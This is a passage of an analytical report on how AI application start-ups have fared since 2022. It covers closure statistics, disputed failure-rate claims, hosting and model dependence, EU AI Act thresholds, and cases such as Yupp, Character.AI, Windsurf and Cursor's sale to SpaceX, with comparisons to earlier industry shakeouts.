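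The dispute over training on other models' output could widen the gap. The House committees say much of China's progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?") that US security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all acted against the practice over the autumn. Chinese companies released no flagship models for about two months, which critics took as confirmation of the committees' claim. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own design work. Despite the crackdown, K3.1 Pro came within a few points of the best closed models. That counts against the claim that Chinese developers only copy, though copying may still have sped them up.

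Owning a model also means relying on a hosting company. Moonshot said in a statement reposted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks, the company that later trained Tenet with Harvey. Cursor and Harvey, two of the best-known firms to build their own models, therefore relied on the same base developer and the same host. A host is easier to replace than a closed model, provided the contract lets the firm take its trained parameters away. The firm would have to repeat its tests after switching, since small numerical differences between hosts' systems can change a model's answers. Hosts can also have conflicting business interests. Tunguz notes that OpenAI now resells open-weight models through Baseten, which helped Harvey train its model for checking documents before a takeover.

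Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes legally responsible as its provider if the change is large enough. The guideline threshold is about a third of the computing used to train the original. The Next Web expects a training run like Harvey's to fall well below that. Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of Composer 2.5's total computing, nearly six times what went into the base model, so it would probably exceed the threshold.

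At its present size, the example firm should route its easy questions to cheap models and not train its own. It can start paying lawyers now to write test contracts with marking lists, perhaps a hundred at first, for about $60,000. The firm could use these to measure how much work a cheap model can safely take over, and to check whether a replacement is good enough if its provider cuts it off. If its use ever approaches 477 billion tokens a month, the contracts would also be the first part of its training data.

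## Reading the outcomes so far: closures, sales and survivors since 2022

The application firms that joined the rush of late 2022 have had four years to find cheaper models, second suppliers and loyal customers. Counting those still in business is hard because private companies can close without announcing it and few disclose whose models they rent.

### What the closure data cover

The most useful figures come from SimpleClosure, which handles the legal and tax work of closing start-ups. Its *The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026) found that AI companies made up 14.4% of the closures it handled between January and June 2026. Its *State of Startup Shutdowns* (2025), which drew on hundreds of closures, put their share at 15.9% in 2025 and 17.7% in 2024.

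SimpleClosure doesn't publish how many companies stayed open, so the falling AI share of closures doesn't show whether AI companies are closing less often. If AI companies were 30% of all young start-ups, a 14.4% share of closures would mean that they closed at about 40% of the rate of other start-ups. If they were 10%, they would have closed at about 1.5 times the rate of other start-ups.

The trend in AI's share of closures is doubtful too. Business software rose from 7.7% of closures in SimpleClosure's 2025 report to 27.3% in the next one, so the company has probably changed how it sorts companies. It also contradicts itself, writing that it saw the fewest AI closures in its history but that AI's share is falling for reasons other than fewer AI companies closing.

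Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups, uses a stricter definition. It counts a company as closed only if it leaves Carta and gives going out of business as the reason. Carta counted 254 closures in the first quarter of 2024 (*Startup shutdowns continued to accelerate in Q1 2024*, 2024). Many companies leave without giving a reason, so the true number is higher. The count covers start-ups of every kind, not just AI companies.

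Most of the AI companies that closed in 2025 were wrappers and other application firms, according to SimpleClosure. It blames shrinking margins as model costs shifted, customers who could leave easily, and rivals that soon offered the same abilities. The median AI company that closed had raised about $2.4 million.

Among 2026 closures where SimpleClosure knew the reason, 28.1% were due to lack of money and 27.6% to founders' own choices, including burnout and disputes. The median AI company still had $30,000 in the bank, from which SimpleClosure infers that founders are stopping early. But $30,000 would not pay two engineers for a month, and many founders therefore had little choice.

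Some closures don't appear in these data because another company hired the team. In an acquihire, the buyer mainly wants the staff and often drops the product. When that happens, customers are no better off than if the company had gone bankrupt. SimpleClosure cites PitchBook data showing that AI acquihires rose from 181 in 2024 to 322 in 2025.

### Failure rates that nobody can trace

Much higher failure figures circulate online. Master of Code, a software development company, states without a source that 90% of AI start-ups failed in 2025, against about 70% of other technology ventures. Clarifai's *Why AI-Native Startups Fail* (2026) claims, citing unnamed studies, that roughly 90% fold within their first year. If that were true, most closures would involve companies less than a year old, but the median AI company in SimpleClosure's 2026 data was 2.3 years old.

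The claim that nine in ten start-ups fail is older than the AI boom, and Fortune (2017) found it untrue. Cambridge Associates, an investment firm, had tracked thousands of venture-backed companies and found that the share returning no more than investors put in had stayed at or below 60% since 2001. Many of those companies were disappointing investments but still in business.

A similar figure, 95%, comes from a 2025 MIT report on AI projects inside large companies, not start-ups. According to Wiblin, 80% of the companies surveyed had never piloted a custom AI tool, and a quarter of those that had reported success within six months. A quarter of 20% is 5%, so most of the other 95% are companies that never ran a pilot.

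CallSphere, an AI vendor, repeats a count of 3,800 closed AI start-ups and credits SimpleClosure, TrueUp and the start-up database Crunchbase. Neither of the SimpleClosure reports contains the number, and the TrueUp page that CallSphere links to tracks layoffs. Without a specific Crunchbase count to check, the figure is not reliable enough to use.

The most plausible of these claims, which Grabstack credits to the research firm CB Insights, is that nearly 40% of more than 14,000 AI start-ups launched in 2024 had shut within about two years. At that rate, 22.5% of the remaining firms would close each year, leaving 28% after five years. That is well below the 44% survival rate of tyre firms that joined the boom late, and below even the 33% rate during the shakeout that followed. But this claim has no traceable original source either, and companies launched in late 2024 had not yet had two years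 to fail. Grabstack also describes all 14,000 as funded teams, which seems too many.

### New firms are still arriving

In the earlier shakeouts entry collapsed while exits rose. AI shows no such collapse yet.

Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026) takes its figures from Stanford University's AI Index, which counts companies in the year they receive an investment of more than $1.5 million and so leaves out self-funded firms such as Kuse. Earlier editions of the AI Index counted about 1,800 companies in 2023 and 2,000 in 2024. The 2024 figure is about a seventh of the 14,000 above. The series identifies AI companies by keywords, so it includes makers of robots and chips.

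More recent data cover start-ups of all kinds. About 3,000 American companies raised pre-seed money, usually a start-up's earliest outside funding, in the first quarter of 2026, in line with earlier quarters, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Pre-Seed Funding Ecosystem Shows Signs of Stability in Early 2026* (2026). Seed deals, the next stage, were at a six-year low, according to The Neuron's *Carta’s CMO Reveals What’s Really Happening to Startups* (2026). According to SimpleClosure, only 24% of companies that raised a large seed round in 2023 had got past that stage, compared with at least 55% of those that did so up to 2020. The 2023 group has had less time to advance, but the gap is wide.

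New firms are therefore still starting, but fewer are getting the money to continue. That may not stop others from starting, because a small team can rent a frontier model with its own savings.

### Closures and a retreat

Yupp closed while it still had users and money. It let people put a question to several of 800 AI models at once for free, and planned to sell data on which answers they preferred to the model makers, who were also its suppliers. It signed up 1.3 million users and had raised $33 million, but announced its closure on 31 March 2026, less than a year after launching. According to techx24's *Yupp shuts down after raising $33M from a16z crypto’s Chris Dixon* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch report, the founders said too few customers wanted the product, partly because the models had improved so quickly. Model makers had also come to prefer feedback from paid specialists. Yupp's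 chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, said in a post quoted by Infinity Compliance that the company would return its remaining money to investors.

Several other products closed in 2026 because of competition. Ollie, an assistant for families that had raised $7.5 million, closed in November. Its chief executive said that competition from other AI assistants had kept it from growing fast enough to attract more funding (Chen, 2026, *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App*). Relay, which automated office tasks, closed in August after five years because large platforms had added similar functions, according to InternetUA's *Кладовище ШІ* ("The AI graveyard", 2026).

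The latest closures are among tools that build apps from a written description, the market Devv moved into. *Anything Shuts Down AI App Builder After $100M Valuation* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anything told users on 6 December that it would stop being an app builder. A year earlier it had announced annualised revenue of $2 million within two weeks of launch. If it based that figure on those two weeks, its actual sales were about $77,000. It had raised $11 million and spent $2 million on its web address. It has not said whether money was the reason for closing. Rocket, an Indian competitor, will close on 31 December after a funding round fell through.

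Anything's customers have 29 days before the apps it hosts for them go offline, fewer than the 42 days the example firm would need to change models. The company is sending them to Replit, a larger competitor, so output could keep growing while the number of firms falls, as in earlier shakeouts.

Copy.ai survived longer by narrowing its market. Like Jasper, it sold a tool for writing marketing copy. After ChatGPT appeared, customers moved to free or cheaper chatbots and to writing features inside products such as Word and Google Docs, according to Sacra's *AI as CRM Operating Layer*. In March 2024 Copy.ai relaunched as a platform for companies' sales and marketing teams. It had more than 15 million users by then, according to *Copy.ai Launches First Ever GTM AI Platform; Surges Past 15 Million Users*, but most of them had presumably come for the simple writing tool. In October 2025, five years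 after its founding and about a year and a half after the relaunch, it sold itself to Fullcast, which makes sales-planning software. *Fullcast Acquires Copy.ai* does not give the price.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai Bankruptcy Is First AI Bubble Domino to Fall*, treats the bankruptcy as the start of something larger. But it is a poor test of whether companies can last on rented models, because Character.AI originally trained its own. In August 2024 Google hired the company's founders and licensed its technology, which McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, describes as a unique way of acquiring a company. Character.AI then relied more on models built by others.

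Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, lists two problems at Character.AI, lawsuits over the deaths of minors and "significant revenue struggles". A rough calculation shows how much model use its revenue could cover. In mid-2025 the company reported about 20 million monthly users and annualised revenue of around $30 million, or 12.5 cents per user per month. That would buy 25,000 tokens at the example firm's price of $5 per million, about enough for one of the lawyer's questions. At GPT-6 Luna's current price of 14 cents per million, it would buy about 900,000, enough for a casual user but not for someone who chats for hours.

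Model costs were therefore a heavy burden in 2025 and probably a lighter one by the time the company failed. The more basic problem was that each user paid so little. The lawsuits made that harder to fix, since in late 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters. Losing its founders must also have hurt the company, but that effect is hard to separate from the others.

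In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, about 3% of its former billion-dollar valuation. The sale is subject to court approval, and the service is due to continue.

### Windsurf's break-up and Cursor's sale

Windsurf, the coding tool that lost much of its access to Claude in 2025, split in two over a weekend that July. When OpenAI's planned purchase collapsed, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive, Varun Mohan, another founder and some of its researchers. Google took no stake in the company and none of its customers. Three days later Cognition acquired the rest, including the product, the brand and most of the staff. Cognition put Windsurf's annualised revenue at $82 million, from more than 350 companies and many individual programmers. Within weeks Cognition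 had laid off some of the staff and offered the others money to leave.

Google paid billions for a few dozen people and a licence, and did not want the business that served Windsurf's customers. An outsider who judged Windsurf by its revenue would have missed most of what buyers valued.

SpaceX bought all of Cursor for shares worth $60 billion. Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, explains the purchase as a way for SpaceX's Grok models to catch up with rivals at writing code. PitchBook was sceptical when the two companies announced the plan in April, because the price was 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue of $2 billion. Revenue then grew quickly enough to weaken that objection. The sale closed on 14 August, and Cursor brought in $608 million between then and 30 September, according to Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*.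 That is about $4.6 billion a year, so SpaceX paid about 13 times annualised revenue.

In its accounts, SpaceX values its purchase of Cursor at $42.5 billion, plus $23.4 billion in share awards that employees earn only if they stay. More than a third of the total therefore pays for future work. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. It still offers models from Anthropic and Google, and Cursor co-founder Michael Truell now works for SpaceX.

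### Does a sale to a model maker count as lasting?

The sale was a success for Cursor's founders and investors, though their gains now depend on SpaceX's share price. Customers kept the product and, so far, the choice of models. Ehsan points out that developers had liked Cursor partly because it felt neutral between models. But its owner now decides how prominently Anthropic's models appear beside Grok.

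Cursor's sale to SpaceX harms competition the most. Cursor was one of the largest independent buyers of models, and providers had to offer it good terms to keep its traffic. SpaceX has a reason to move that traffic to Grok even when a competitor's model is better. Windsurf's sale to Cognition did less damage because Cognition is also an application firm and still has to shop for most of its models.

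The three tests of lasting measure whether a business could have continued without a buyer. Cursor had probably just reached that point. Its gross margin had turned slightly positive, it had its own model for part of its work, and its customers kept paying after Claude Code arrived. But according to *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026), it wanted SpaceX's computing power to build models that were, in Cursor's words, "more economical to run". I would say Cursor lasted as a product but not as a company.

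### Firms that are still independent

Harvey, founded in 2022, is the most prominent application firm to have stayed independent, but it has needed a lot of investors' money to do so. If its June gross margin of −50% had still held in August, when its revenue was running at $350 million a year, it would have been losing $175 million a year before paying engineers or salespeople. The $550 million it raised in September would have covered about three years of that loss. Investors expect Harvey to do far more than survive, since they valued it at about 39 times its revenue.

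Gamma, which uses models from several providers to make presentations from written requests, is a smaller and more encouraging case. In November 2025 it reported more than $100 million in annualised revenue, about 50 employees and a profit. These are the company's own figures, and they are a year old. They matter because customers were paying for Gamma even though ChatGPT and Claude can also make slides. Its profit also means it could continue if investors lost interest, which Harvey could not do in June.

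### Four years in, compared with earlier booms

Earlier industries took anywhere from a few years to several decades to reach their largest number of firms.

| Industry | First firms | Most firms | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| American televisions | 1946 | around 1949 | 3 |
| American cars | about 1895 | 1909 | 14 |
| American tyres | about 1896 | 1922 | 26 |
| American lasers | early 1960s | about 1996 | 35 |
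| AI applications | 2020, with a rush from late 2022 | no clear peak yet | 4 to 6 so far |

AI applications could already be past the point at which television makers began to disappear, or only a third of the way to the point at which the number of carmakers peaked. Television is the more worrying comparison because its early firms entered in a rush, as AI firms have. Nobody in those earlier industries could have been sure of the peak when it came. The number of tyre makers fell by more than half in the seven years after 1922, but a single bad year in 1923 would have looked like an ordinary setback.

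The age at which AI companies close is weak evidence of how durable they are. AI companies in SimpleClosure's data closed at a median age of 2.3 years, against 3.8 for other companies. But only one in five of the AI companies had incorporated before 2023, and a company founded in 2023 cannot close at age five until 2028. The median would be low even if AI companies were as durable as any others.

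Survivorship bias makes the record look better than it is, because surveys of margins and retention reach only firms that are still open. If five firms have gross margins of 60% and five have 10%, the average is 35%. If three of the weaker firms then close, the average rises to 46%, although no firm has improved. Some of the rise in margins from one year's survey to the next could come from this. The cases in the news are also firms that raised millions of dollars. Small, self-funded firms can disappear without notice, like the Chinese thesis-writing tool, or quietly keep earning a modest profit.

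Abundant funding also postpones closures. AI companies received $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion that investors put into American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to SimpleClosure. Most of it went to a few giants, and Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in one round, more than all American start-ups raised in deals of under $100 million. Some of this money helps model providers sell finished products cheaply in competition with application firms, but application firms also receive some of it directly. *State of Private Markets* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the venture funding raised by Carta's customers in early 2026 went to AI companies. Carta also counted 421 sales of start-ups in the first half of the year, a record for that period (*For startups seeking an exit in 2026, AI-powered growth is the difference*, 2026). Some of those start-ups would have closed instead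 in a year with less funding.

The median company in SimpleClosure's data closed 2.28 years after it last raised money. An application firm that last raised money in mid-2025 would reach that point in autumn 2027, and SimpleClosure expects the fate of the current group of AI companies to be decided between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Until then, no AI figure is good enough to replace the 44% figure from the tyre industry as a first estimate of five-year survival. If the untraceable CB Insights figure is right, the estimate should fall to about 28%.
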